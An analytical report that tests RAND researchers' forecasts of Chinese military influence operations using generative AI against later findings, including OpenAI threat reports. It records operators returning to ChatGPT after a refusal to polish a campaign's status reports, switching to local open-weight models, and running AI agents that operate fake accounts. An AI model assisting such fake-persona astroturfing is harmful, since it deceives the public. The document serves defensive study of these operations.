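# Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga's forecasts of Chinese military influence operations using generative AI, checked against events

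## Who made the forecasts, and what evidence did they rest on?

Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga specialises in Chinese influence operations, which are organised efforts to shape what a target audience believes or does. They are covert when the sponsor hides its involvement. He made his forecasts as a policy researcher at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation that works largely for the US government. In 2023 he and four colleagues warned that generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, could let China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), run very large networks of convincing fake people on foreign social media. The PLA is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party and one of several bodies in the party-state (the Party and the government organs it directs) that run influence operations.

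Checking the warning against events means asking separately whether Chinese operators adopted generative AI, whether they used it as predicted, whether the PLA was among them, and whether it made their campaigns more effective.

### The texts and their authors

Four texts carry the forecasts:

- June 2023: Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2023), *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare*, a long report under his name alone, which the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment sponsored. He finished the research in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
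- September 2023: Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2023), *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media*. It has five authors, with the behavioural scientist William Marcellino first. They drafted it in February 2023 and updated it lightly in May.
- February 2024: Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024), *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, his solo testimony to a US congressional commission on China.
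- October 2024: Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, *Dr. Li Bicheng, or How China Learned to Stop Worrying*, a 183-page study, again with five authors.

The forecasts about generative AI are largely joint work. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's testimony is his own, but it draws heavily on the five-author paper. The long study of Li Bicheng, the Chinese researcher at the centre of the case, came out a year after the warning. In 2023 the discussion of Li took up only a few pages.

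Beauchamp-Mustafaga had already been reading this literature for some time. In *Cognitive Domain Operations* (2019), he singled out one of Li's papers three months after it appeared. He also worked with Scott Harold and Jeffrey Hornung on a broader RAND report, *Chinese Disinformation Efforts on Social Media*.

### What the PLA thinks it is doing

In the mid-2000s the PLA developed the "Three Warfares" concept, which consists of psychological, public opinion and legal warfare. Social media manipulation fell under public opinion warfare. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga's testimony, since the late 2010s this concept has increasingly been replaced by cognitive domain operations, which are military activities aimed at how an adversary thinks and decides. Advocates of the newer concept divide war into physical, information and cognitive domains. They reason that a war ends when the enemy decides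 to give up, so that decision should be the target. Besides fake social media accounts, the concept covers directed-energy weapons and research on improving soldiers' own cognition.

It is also unsettled. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's National Defense University, lists new domains of warfare from the deep sea to biology but omits cognition. The PLA's dictionary dates from 2011, before the term came into wide use.

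Much of the PLA's interest in influence operations began as fear. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 2019 article traced three phases. In 2005, PLA writers borrowed the "cognitive domain" from American doctrine and applied it to commanders' decisions in wartime. Between 2013 and 2016, after the Arab Spring, they worried that Washington would use social media to bring down the Party. They then began to discuss using similar methods on foreign publics, in peacetime as well as war.

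Base 311 matters most here, as the only PLA unit publicly known to be dedicated to influence operations. It is near Fuzhou, across the strait from Taiwan, and has historically aimed radio and television propaganda at the island. For some time its commander was also chairman of China Huayi Broadcasting Corporation, according to The Cipher Brief's *China's Information Operations Are Heating Up*. RAND's researchers treat the company as a front for the base. From 2015 Base 311 belonged to the Strategic Support Force, which combined the PLA's cyber, space, electronic and psychological units. The PLA has since broken up that branch, and psychological warfare now falls within a group of three new forces that answer directly to the Central Military Commission, the top military command, according to the Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025).

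Outsiders know about the thinking of Base 311's staff through what the staff publish. In 2018 four of its engineers wrote about the equipment that cognitive domain operations would need. They named Facebook, Twitter and LINE, a messaging app popular in Taiwan, and admitted that the PLA had done little research on technology for operating on such platforms. The same year two authors who listed Huayi as their employer described how to spread a political message on Facebook by joining existing communities, chatting about harmless things without drawing attention, and introducing the message at the right moment. Marcellino and colleagues read this as a probable how-to guide.

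The plan needs people who know foreign languages and cultures, and PLA researchers routinely complain that they have too few. Translation software can handle the words, but the RAND authors think the cultural gap is harder to close. They partly blame the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, because it also keeps the PLA from knowing how Americans talk. In a 2017 article, a graduate student at a PLA political academy explained how to adapt mainland Mandarin to the phrasing of Southern Min, a language spoken in Taiwan, because other users of a Taiwanese forum would otherwise spot the outsider at once. Much of the forecast depends on this shortage being the main constraint, since a language model is close to an ideal remedy for a lack of people who can pass as locals but helps much less with other problems.

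### Reading plans instead of posts

Beauchamp-Mustafaga prefers to study what he calls inputs, the journal articles, textbooks, patents and military newspapers in which Chinese officers and engineers discuss what they would like to do. Most research on Chinese influence operations starts from posts, which he calls outputs. After a platform removes a network of accounts, analysts use the posts to infer what the operators wanted. In a 2021 article for China Brief, *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan*, he and Jessica Drun argued that the debate over Taiwan focused too much on the effects of disinformation and neglected the planning behind it.

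Research papers can reveal work that would not be visible in posts from removed networks. One example from the testimony is a 2021 paper by researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the Strategic Support Force. They trained models on the tweets of 21 prominent American politicians, used the models to predict the leanings of 20 senators and governors, and had intelligence analysts check the results. Beauchamp-Mustafaga interpreted this as a way to choose which candidates to support or oppose.

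For the 2023 report, Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged each article by its journal and its author's affiliation, expertise and government funding. For example, he set aside a 2020 article on AI and psychological warfare because its author taught humanities at a forestry university and had no military connection. He considered none of his sources authoritative alone, and he did not try to check whether the technologies they described would work.

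The study of outputs covers only campaigns that have been detected, and researchers can seldom identify the organisation responsible. The study of inputs misses whatever the PLA keeps secret, and researchers cannot tell whether a proposal is an actual plan or a bid for funding. In his testimony, Beauchamp-Mustafaga assumes that the PLA is a relatively high performer, partly because hardly anyone has managed to attribute an operation to it. That could be right, but the lack of attributions could also mean that the PLA is doing very little.

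### Li Bicheng's machine

Li Bicheng spent his career at PLA research institutions until 2016, when he moved to Huaqiao University, a civilian institution in Fujian, the same province as Base 311. He now lists only the university as his affiliation. The RAND authors judge that he probably keeps his military ties, because he still writes with PLA co-authors and, according to the testimony, receives PLA money. But the two grants that Marcellino and colleagues identify by number come from the National Social Science Fund, which pays for civilian academic research.

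In October 2016 Li published a design for a system of "online public opinion struggle" in the journal *National Defense Technology*. He called for better "online information deception" and "online public opinion guidance", meaning putting out false material and steering what people say about it.

Li became known at RAND for a later paper, published in June 2019. He wrote it with Xiong Yao, also of Huaqiao, and Hu Huaping, who must be the co-author from Base 311, since Beauchamp-Mustafaga places the other two at the university. It came out months after Taiwanese officials had blamed the Strategic Support Force for meddling in the island's 2018 elections. Li and his co-authors wanted to replace manually run fake identities with software that writes posts and chooses when to publish them. They complained that for existing accounts, "post generation is mechanized without regard for personality,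 occupation, and age differences", so platforms easily identify and delete the posts.

The September 2023 RAND paper describes the complaint as being about traditional social bots (accounts that software runs wholly or partly) and paid commenters in general. The testimony presents it as a complaint about the PLA's own posts. Only the second reading would make the sentence evidence that the PLA was already running such accounts.

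Li's proposed system has five capabilities. Marcellino and colleagues went through them and asked which ones language models could supply.

| What Li's system should do | What the RAND authors expected of language models |
|---|---|
| 1. Receive a picture of public opinion, and orders, from a command centre | They name no contribution |
| 2. Choose a text generator to fit the topic, style and emotional tone in the orders, and write posts with set character traits | Will help |
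| 3. Adjust timing and methods to the current state of online opinion | May help |
| 4. Publish the posts according to set habits and timing | May help |
| 5. Coordinate several automated agents | May help |

The second capability is a very good fit, because three years before ChatGPT, Li described roughly what a chatbot does when a user asks it to write as a retired nurse from Ohio. The three "may help" entries depend on models that plan and act unprompted, which were experimental in the spring of 2023. The list omits getting accounts and keeping them from being shut down, which the RAND authors expected generative AI to leave unchanged. Elsewhere, in a passage that The Washington Times (2024) quoted from the later RAND study, Li treats defeating the enemy's account verification as the basis for everything his bots do afterwards.

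In January 2023 Li and a co-author, Gong, published work on putting emotion into machine-written text. They used a modified version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and the RAND authors classed the result as pre-generative AI. In another 2023 article Li argued that opinion guidance now required producing large numbers of posts automatically.

The 2024 study widened the base considerably. Smith and colleagues drew on more than 220 Chinese-language journal articles, along with more than 20 English-language conference papers by Li, as Yang (2024) reported in *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns*. They devoted a chapter to his career and research, with sections on his funding and the 2016 move, and they set out his idea of a campaign in six steps:

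1. Find the key information.
2. Choose the media to carry the message.
3. Produce content for each platform.
4. Pick the timing and manner of delivery.
5. Push the material from many sources until it becomes a "hot spot".
6. Shape the surroundings further and widen the influence.

People would still supervise, but the software would take over most of the labour.

The study added two findings that bear directly on the forecast. First, Chinese researchers had gone beyond diagrams and were building a simulated social network, a "supernetwork", to test whether machine-written posts shifted opinion the intended way. Second, the RAND authors carried out a technical evaluation and concluded that existing language models were already good enough to run Li's system, and that China probably had the capacity to put it into operation. The evaluation did not establish whether anyone in the PLA had decided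 to do so.

The study also reported that Hu Huaping had analysed how social media affected Donald Trump's first impeachment. The RAND authors took this as a clear sign that he was working on content for American political arguments, which would extend the interest well beyond Base 311's usual target.

### From one researcher to an army

The RAND authors have given different answers about how much Li's papers can establish about the PLA's plans. In his solo report, Beauchamp-Mustafaga found it hard to determine whether the more ambitious psychological warfare researchers were mainstream or "outliers competing for resources". The September 2023 paper says Li "has likely helped" the PLA put AI to use. A month later, in the TIME article *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino (2023) called him "no outlier" and "the ultimate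 insider". A year after that, RAND's newsletter said only that he "may be" the Chinese military's leading expert on generative AI. The newsletter's wording seems closest to what the evidence supports.

There are good reasons to take Li seriously. Someone at the one known influence unit co-wrote the 2019 paper, and the unit's engineers had asked for related tools in 2018. Other military authors want the same thing. A 2022 article called for the PLA to have the courage to use social bots and drown out the enemy's networks. In April 2023, researchers at a state electronics company that supplies PLA command systems described bots built on ChatGPT, with personalities and opinions, that could hold long conversations without anyone noticing they were bots. Even without Li's writing, the sources show that the idea was in circulation.

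The published case contains no evidence of procurement or development, such as a contract, budget line or order to a unit, that would connect Li's design to a working system. Yang reported that Li wrote in 2023 that automated posting was still inefficient and that China still relied on human labour for it. This was seven years after his first design, and he would probably not have described a system in service that way unless he could not mention it.

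One man's bibliography cannot show how common the idea is, so a wider sample would help. Smith and colleagues partly provided this in a chapter comparing Li with other Chinese authors. For a later paper on the PLA's use of AI in general, RAND (2026) compiled more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. A collection like that can show whether an idea has spread through an institution.

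The RAND authors report a fair amount of evidence against their own forecasts. An April 2023 article in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, said the full application of generative AI in the military field was still "relatively far away". It cited a lack of relevant training data, commanders' distrust of models they cannot inspect, and ethical problems. The article is weaker evidence about propaganda because it considered all military uses, and errors in propaganda posts need not be deadly. The same electronics researchers who admired ChatGPT's potential estimated that Chinese companies were two to three years behind it and the military industry was further behind. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought that view might already be out of date by February 2024, and added that even the original ChatGPT would be more than adequate for the PLA's basic needs.

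The most awkward gap in the evidence is that researchers in the Strategic Support Force, who would probably have supported the development of any such system, had published relatively little on generative AI by early 2024. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that he had no direct evidence of the PLA adopting generative AI for influence operations. He said this could reflect the limits of open sources, slow adoption, or a decision that it was not worth pursuing. His method offers no good way to choose between these explanations, because it treats publications as a sign of intent, and a unit that had started building such a system in earnest might well stop publishing.

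## What did the forecasts say, and how can they be tested?

Marcellino and colleagues open their September 2023 paper by asking the reader to imagine an online friend that is really software, run by a foreign government alongside thousands or even millions more like it. The friend supports the same team as the reader, gets American jokes, perhaps writes in "Pittsburghese", and posts pictures of the dog on the living-room rug. It mentions politics just often enough to make its views clear.

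Astroturfing means using fake accounts to create the appearance of broad public support for a view. Russia and China were already doing it in 2023. The central forecast is that generative AI would make it much more convincing, and most of the other predictions follow from that.

### From crude bots to plausible people

The authors divide social media manipulation into three generations:

- **Generation 1.0**, from about 2010, used simple programs that posted text around the clock. People wrote most of the material. The bots could not hold a conversation, so they were easy to spot.
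- **Generation 2.0** used early machine learning. Bots took material from the internet to fill out their profiles, kept more natural hours and managed short exchanges. Deepfakes belong here too, such as the 2022 video in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his troops to surrender.
- **Generation 3.0** uses generative AI to produce original text and pictures in bulk. The same models might also decide when and where to post.

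Beauchamp-Mustafaga and his co-authors expect the third generation's main advance to be in "the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message". They regard a better fake article as an incremental gain, and a huge network of accounts that look and act like people as a radical one. This reasoning fits how astroturfing works, because a reader who believes that thousands of ordinary people hold a view does not need to see it argued well.

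The boundary between generations affects what counts as evidence. By 2023, Chinese operators had reportedly used AI-generated faces as profile pictures and hired a British company to make videos with synthetic presenters. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and his co-authors put both in generation 2.0, though they concede in a footnote that deepfakes are technically generative AI. By their definitions, a synthetic newsreader shows that China is using AI but does little to confirm the main forecast.

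### Four expected gains

The first forecast concerns *authenticity*. A bot could reply sensibly to strangers and post custom pictures of its invented life. The forecast covers only short exchanges, and a long conversation might still expose the bot.

*Replacement of labour* by generative AI would let operators produce convincing posts without many human writers. Previously, operators who used fewer writers got worse posts. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and his co-authors say, however, that they do not know how much a shortage of labour had held China back.

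*Scale at lower cost* is supposed to follow, because after the initial set-up "the costs do not increase as you scale". That seems too strong. In January 2023 Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, had worked through the arithmetic. Suppose a propagandist earns *w* an hour and can write *L_h* posts or review *L_r* machine-written posts in that time, and that a share *p* of the machine's posts is usable. A human post costs *w / L_h*. The reviewer has to read 1/*p* machine posts to find a usable one, so that post costs about *w / (p × L_r)*, ignoring the small cost of running the model. The machine is cheaper when

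*L_r / L_h > 1 / p*

If one in five machine-written posts is usable, using the machine saves money once a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, which is easy to do. But the wage bill still grows with every post a person checks, so the flat cost curve in the RAND paper holds only if nobody checks the output.

*Lower detection* is the last gain. Platforms had often caught Chinese and Russian networks because many accounts posted identical text, but a language model can word every post differently. The paper predicted an arms race between generation and detection, with detection behind at first.

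### The claims, one by one

The paper contains nine claims that later events could bear on. Their wording varies a good deal in firmness.

| Claim | How firmly the authors put it | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will soon have its own technical means for generation 3.0 | "Reasonable to assume", "if desired" | Chinese models that write convincing posts for foreign readers | Chinese models that stay too weak for short posts |
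| The threats emerge in months, not years | A scenario readers "should prepare for" | Networks of AI personas by the end of 2024 | No such networks until later |
| A whole country can be targeted with tailored content by 2024 | "Offers the potential" | One campaign with different material for many American groups | Very little, since a potential can go unused |
| Astroturfing rises sharply | "Likely to increase dramatically" | More and larger networks with original text | Networks of the old size, or more copied text |
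| Paid promotion and crudely edited media decline | "May diminish" | Operators who drop adverts and recycled pictures | Operators who keep both and add AI |
| Impersonation, comment flooding and invented testimonials become cheap | "Now possible", "capable of" | Operators who use AI for these | Models that do them badly |
| Networks become harder to detect | "Much harder" | Networks that survive longer | Platforms that catch them as fast as before |
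| Fake accounts replace content as the bottleneck | "May be the new limiting factor" | Fluent posts from accounts that platforms soon remove | Durable accounts with poor posts |
| Limits on Western models will not stop China | "Very likely" | Operators who get round bans or switch models | Operators who go back to writing by hand |

Many of these claims concern what becomes possible, so they could all be true even if no one acted on the possibilities. The astroturfing claim is a better test because it specifies what operators will do and in which direction. But it has no baseline, and the detection claim makes it harder to test. If AI makes fake people harder to find, few would be found even if the forecasts were right. Useful evidence therefore has to come from somewhere other than the posts, such as companies that can see what users ask their models to write.

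The paper's treatment of fake accounts is uneven. It says early on that getting accounts has never been a great hurdle for such operators, but its recommendations suggest that this may become the main one and urge platforms to make new accounts harder to open. Both could be true, since a cheap supply of disposable accounts is enough for spam but not for a persona that needs months to make friends.

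Their case that China could get round Western restrictions is stronger. Users in China quickly found ways into ChatGPT although OpenAI did not serve the country. Someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model online days after its limited release. There were already many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. At least 30 Chinese companies and institutions were building their own models by April 2023. Adapting a language model to imitate a particular group might take only about 100 labelled examples.

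The authors also suggested an early sign to watch for: Chinese work on language models trained on Taiwanese text, such as posts from PTT, a forum similar to Reddit. They warned that China's first attempts might be "experimental and poor" but thought these would still confirm its intent. Counting such attempts is reasonable for intelligence analysts, but it is a lenient test of the forecast, because clumsy posts would confirm intent without showing any of the four gains.

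### The warnings about 2024

The claims were firmer in the press than in the paper. At RAND's briefing for the paper, Beauchamp-Mustafaga called Taiwan's 2024 presidential election "logically the next target", according to Defense One's *How China could use generative AI to manipulate the globe on Taiwan*. The researchers inferred this from China's earlier conduct and said they had no specific information behind it.

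In their October 2023 essay for TIME, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino wrote that Chinese manipulation "will be" greater in volume and much cheaper. They kept the word "likely" only for the improvement in quality. They described Li Bicheng's articles as a sign of a coming "AI-assisted flood" and urged Washington and the platforms to act before the 2024 elections. They acknowledged that a large Chinese network Meta had recently exposed still seemed to be the work of humans, with marginal results.

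Beauchamp-Mustafaga's solo essay that November, *Biden Should Call China's Bluff on Responsible AI* (RAND, 2023), is more careful about elections. He wrote that generative AI did not change how likely China was to interfere in 2024, but would "very likely" make any interference more effective. This forecast is conditional, so nobody could have tested it if Beijing had stayed out of the elections. He also wrote that the technology would probably be adopted quickly and push China's efforts "into hyperdrive".

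Both essays cite a Microsoft report that Chinese-affiliated accounts had begun posting AI-generated images. The TIME essay treats the report as validating the authors' concerns, and the November essay says such reports confirm many of the "worst-case fears". The November essay's example is a distorted picture of the Statue of Liberty. The picture is an improvement in messaging, which the September paper had called incremental, and provides no evidence about convincing fake people.

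### When does the clock start?

"Months rather than years" could be counted from the February 2023 draft or from publication seven months later. The end of 2024 seems a fair deadline because it is less than two years after either date.

In February, while the paper was being written, language models could take in two to four pages of text at a time. By May, that figure had to be revised to eight pages, and reportedly 40.

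The delay matters more for the paper's statement that there was no evidence yet of Beijing using generative AI to create and publish social media content. The Microsoft report came out in the same month as the paper and dated the first such images to around March. Some adoption had therefore probably begun before the May update, and readers had evidence of it by the time they could read the forecast. The forecast deserves credit as a prediction made in February, but counting it as a successful prediction from September would be too generous.

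### "Not whether"

In February 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that "the question is not whether" the PLA would adopt generative AI in its cyber operations but how quickly and how well. His stated reason was the Party's emphasis on developing AI in general, which is a good reason to expect the PLA to try the technology somewhere but weaker support for this particular use. It also does not rule out a possibility he had raised six pages earlier, that the PLA had decided against using generative AI for influence operations.

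The claim has no deadline, so it cannot strictly be proved wrong. If no evidence appears in a given year, a defender can answer that the PLA has not adopted generative AI yet or has hidden its use well. The word "adopt" is also broad. One officer who uses a chatbot to polish a Facebook post has adopted generative AI in some sense, so the weakest version of the claim is almost certainly true but not very interesting.

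The claim needs a date and a threshold to be useful. One possible test is whether, by the end of 2026, there was good evidence that a PLA unit regularly used generative AI to run fake accounts abroad. A lack of such evidence would not refute the forecast, but it should lower confidence in it to the extent that such a programme would have left traces.

The testimony makes a more precise prediction, which The Washington Times quoted from the hearing. Social media had let the PLA run *targeted* operations, which reach chosen groups, and generative AI might let it run *tailored* ones, with material written for each group. This can be checked, because sending every group the same text is not tailoring. The newspaper also reported that China's military had found the older approach costly and easy to detect. The written testimony cites a single article from June 2023 for that judgement.

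American officials were in a similar position that week. A member of Congress asked the heads of the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency whether they had evidence that the Party was using AI to interfere in the coming election. Neither offered any, but Jen Easterly, who led the cybersecurity agency, deferred to the intelligence community and said, "We should expect it."

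### The authors' own doubts

Marcellino and colleagues were unsure how much even convincing influence campaigns achieve. They cited research in which such campaigns failed to change strongly held opinions, and noted that pro-Western campaigns attributed to the US government had little influence. Their main reason for thinking the operations work was that America's adversaries seemed to believe they did. A few months later, Beauchamp-Mustafaga weakened that argument by telling the commission that Chinese officials might be wasting money on ineffective campaigns because they thought Xi Jinping wanted them. If so, even heavy use of AI would be weak evidence that the campaigns worked.

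The other doubt concerns the Party's control over speech. Chinese covert campaigns had mostly repeated domestic propaganda themes, even though a covert account should be free to say things an official newspaper cannot. A believable American would presumably criticise Beijing now and then, and it was unclear whether the Party would let its software do that. Chinese experts had already seen the risk when they asked ChatGPT about the origins of COVID-19 and it answered "China". Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought officials might avoid the technology for fear of a backlash, or build politically reliable models that would probably perform worse. In the cost formula, political mistakes lower the share of usable posts and make it harder to do without a human reviewer.

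Beauchamp-Mustafaga also judged that publicly available Chinese models were "very likely" to follow approved narratives, simply because of domestic censorship rules. Foreigners who used them might absorb the Party's views without any fake accounts. He had found no PLA author who proposed doing this deliberately.

### What other forecasters expected

By early 2023, other researchers shared much of the forecast. Goldstein and colleagues, from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown, built on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts. They too expected campaigns to become cheaper and larger, with more varied text that would be harder to discover, and they expected AI to help propagandists who did not know their target's language or culture. They thought very few measures would stop a well-resourced, uncooperative state from building its own models. The RAND report cites them for several of these points.

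Goldstein and colleagues made more limited claims. They had high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations but said it was unclear exactly how they would be used, and they said their projections of the technology were "not intended as explicit forecasts". They did not focus on any particular country. In 2023, a security expert in Scientific American similarly called the technology "uniquely suited to internet-era propaganda" but left open how effective it would be.

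The two groups also emphasised different things. Goldstein and colleagues expected AI to bring in new propagandists and strengthen firms that sell influence for hire, and they gave more weight to persuasive messages. They also noted that operators might not bother with convincing personas, which take time to create and which platforms can quickly delete. Some propagandists therefore settle for distracting people with a mass of posts, where quality matters much less. For them, a language model would mainly be a cheaper way to produce those posts.

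That possibility is the strongest challenge to the RAND forecast, because China would still be using the technology, but for a different purpose. Nearly everyone would expect Chinese operators to use chatbots to translate slogans and write more spam. The RAND forecast was more distinctive in predicting that China, with the PLA as a likely user, would soon create lasting fake personas that could pass as locals.

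## What have AI companies found Chinese operators doing with generative AI?

Chinese operators started with AI-made images. Those that Microsoft reported in September 2023 drew more engagement from real users than earlier material had. That December the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, published *Shadow Play*, a report on a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that used synthetic voices to praise Chinese technology and belittle America's. The channels had collected about 120 million views. If most of those views were real, Chinese-linked material could find an audience without fake people who could pass as locals, which neither case involved.

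Evidence of AI-generated text followed in May 2024, when OpenAI first described how Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network of fake accounts, used its models. Meta had linked the network in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Its operators used OpenAI's models to write posts in several languages and to work on a website that attacked Chinese dissidents. Chinese operators had therefore begun basic use of generative AI well before the end of 2024, the fairest deadline for the RAND forecast.

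### The 2024 American elections

American officials did not find the "AI-assisted flood" that Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino had warned of in TIME. In September 2024, six weeks before the presidential election, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, said China was using AI to shape how people abroad saw it and to amplify divisive American issues. The office had not seen China use AI in any specific operation to change an election's outcome. It said AI had sped up foreign influence work but had not yet transformed it. Officials also judged that Beijing was trying to influence some down-ballot races but staying out of the presidential race.

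Two years later, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) reported that Russia, Iran and China had all used at least rudimentary AI against American voters in past elections. The two accounts are compatible, since China could have used AI on voters on a small scale without trying to influence who won. The forecasters correctly predicted that Chinese operators would adopt generative AI, but they were wrong, or at least early, about the volume.

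Spamouflage was still active before the 2026 midterms. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) reports that the research firm Graphika found accounts whose tactics closely resembled those of 2024. Graphika described the accounts and their themes but did not establish whether AI wrote the posts. If it did, the large improvement in models since 2024 had not visibly changed Spamouflage's tactics.

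### The main cases of 2025 and 2026

Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's threat reports, which describe misuse that the company has found and stopped on its own services. OpenAI usually rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (one platform, with no spread) to 6. A Category 2 operation generally appears on several platforms, with little sign that real people shared its material. An operation can reach Category 4 only if mainstream media pick it up.

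OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered three influence operations of likely Chinese origin. An October 2025 update under the same title added a fourth. OpenAI then published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026).

| Operation | Likely operator | Use of ChatGPT | Reach |
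|---|---|---|---|
| "Sneer Review", June 2025 | Unknown; one user claimed to work for the propaganda department | Short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu; a staff performance review | Low Category 3 at most |
| "Uncle Spam", June 2025 | Unknown | Posts on both sides of American arguments; logos for invented veterans | Category 2 |
| "VAGue Focus", June 2025 | Unknown | Posts and biographies for fake journalists and analysts; translation | Low Category 2 |
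| "Nine—emdash Line", October 2025 | Unknown | Posts about the Philippines, Vietnam, Hong Kong and the US | Category 2 |
| "Cyber special operations", February 2026 | A person associated with Chinese law enforcement | Editing of internal status reports | No rating; most posts that OpenAI found drew no engagement |
| "Data Center Bandwagon", June 2026 | A private firm with provincial government clients | Comments and images from supposed Americans; work reports | No sign of spread |
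| "Tech and Tariffs", June 2026 | Unknown; users wrote in the vocabulary of the police | Comments and political cartoons | Category 1 |

The February 2026 case is the most informative because OpenAI could read the user's own account of the campaign. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and who soon became prime minister. The plan included negative comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, and posts to stir up anger over living costs and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked for help with its wording.

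OpenAI's investigators then searched for a hashtag from the status report that means "right-wing symbiont". They found it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site. In November the accounts switched to a version in more idiomatic Japanese. The operators had apparently launched a campaign in Japan with a slogan that sounded slightly foreign, the kind of mistake the RAND authors expected language models to fix.

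Targeting Takaichi was a small part of the work. The user's other documents described a standing effort that the police called "cyber special operations". The documents listed more than 100 tactics, many meant to wear down Chinese dissidents. The effort had produced millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones.

### Where the predictions did well

Comment flooding is the clearest success. For one "Sneer Review" video, which falsely accused the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film, the operators generated 220 comments. TikTok showed 199 comments on the video, so most of those probably came from ChatGPT. The fake commenters were much less convincing. An account with a Korean name posted in Urdu, and accounts with Thai and Hebrew names posted in English. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and his RAND coauthors had expected the big advance to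 be in more convincing personas, but here the operators had improved only the text of the comments.

A year later, the operators paid more attention to who appeared to be posting. The "Data Center Bandwagon" users posed as students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States. One of their work reports, about Facebook, recommended creating trustworthy personas with a daily life, who would post about lifestyle and current affairs and stay active for a long time. This closely resembles the fake friend with the dog on the rug in the RAND paper, but OpenAI did not find an account that had successfully carried out the plan.

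The operators also tailored some of their content. "Uncle Spam" argued for and against tariffs, sometimes in the same working session, and created personas of American veterans who were critical of the government. "Tech and Tariffs" produced material in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters that Taiwanese readers use. Beauchamp-Mustafaga had forecast much finer tailoring, aimed at many American subgroups.

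The RAND researchers had also wondered whether the Party would let its fake personas depart from the official line. In "Nine—emdash Line", one operator attacked two Hong Kong democracy activists, then had a second account praise their courage and complain about the silence in Hong Kong. OpenAI called this unusual. The "Tech and Tariffs" users were more typical. They told ChatGPT to draw cartoons that included Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping.

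Events best supported Beauchamp-Mustafaga's prediction that limits on Western models would not stop China. The Takaichi campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. The same user reported that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, but such models were free to download and good enough for short posts. Yet the operators who attacked American AI policy in 2026 used American AI, and OpenAI could not explain why.

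The closest match to Li Bicheng's design appeared in 2026. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* described campaigns in which hundreds of AI agents, programs that operate software and complete tasks by themselves, ran fake accounts on several platforms. The agents ran on open Chinese models and handled every stage, from creating the accounts to filling them with posts and coordinating the messages. Officials and researchers attributed one campaign to the Chinese state and called all of them crude.

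This is good evidence that a Chinese state body has tried full automation, but the sources were anonymous and the story doesn't give the size or target of the Chinese campaign. Meta's August 2026 report, which called the use of AI a "technically significant development", named Iranian and Israeli campaigns as examples. The timing is also more than a year later than "months rather than years" implied.

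### People, influencers and bad memes

Beauchamp-Mustafaga and his colleagues at RAND expected software to replace much of the labour. But one of the status reports OpenAI saw counted 300 operators in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The "Sneer Review" performance review began with instructions to log in to each account and check that it worked. In October 2025, after looking at more than 40 networks of all nationalities, OpenAI concluded that operators were repeatedly adding AI to their existing routines instead of building new ones around it.

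The same 300 people may have produced more with AI, so a large staff does not prove that it saved no labour. Finding out would require comparing the same unit before and after it adopted AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes such a comparison, but for a surveillance unit. This Chinese unit, which gathers intelligence on religious affairs, once had many teams of analysts. It had shrunk to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. AI can therefore probably replace staff in the Chinese security system, though reading about people may be easier to automate than impersonating them.

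Operators also kept using older tactics. The anti-Takaichi material included a photomontage that put her beside a nationalist leader, and cartoons that one account labelled as AI-generated. The operators said they had asked Japanese influencers for support. In "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators planned to pose as immigrants and write to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in America, urging him to talk about the failures of US policy. They also planned to combine ordinary posts with Facebook adverts. OpenAI reported no purchase, but their plan to advertise counts against the prediction that paid promotion might diminish.

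The operators seem to have wanted influencers because they are real people with real followers, which makes them plausible messengers. RAND researchers had expected generative AI to fill that role.

### How far did the posts travel?

The best single figure comes from the operators. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts by the user's unit on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. A unit reporting on its own work has reason to exaggerate its success, so the figure is unlikely to be too low. However, it leaves out posts that fell just short of 300, and some of the shares may have come from the unit's own accounts. The campaigns mostly failed to spread, but the figure does not separate AI-written posts from the rest, so it cannot be used to judge whether AI helped.

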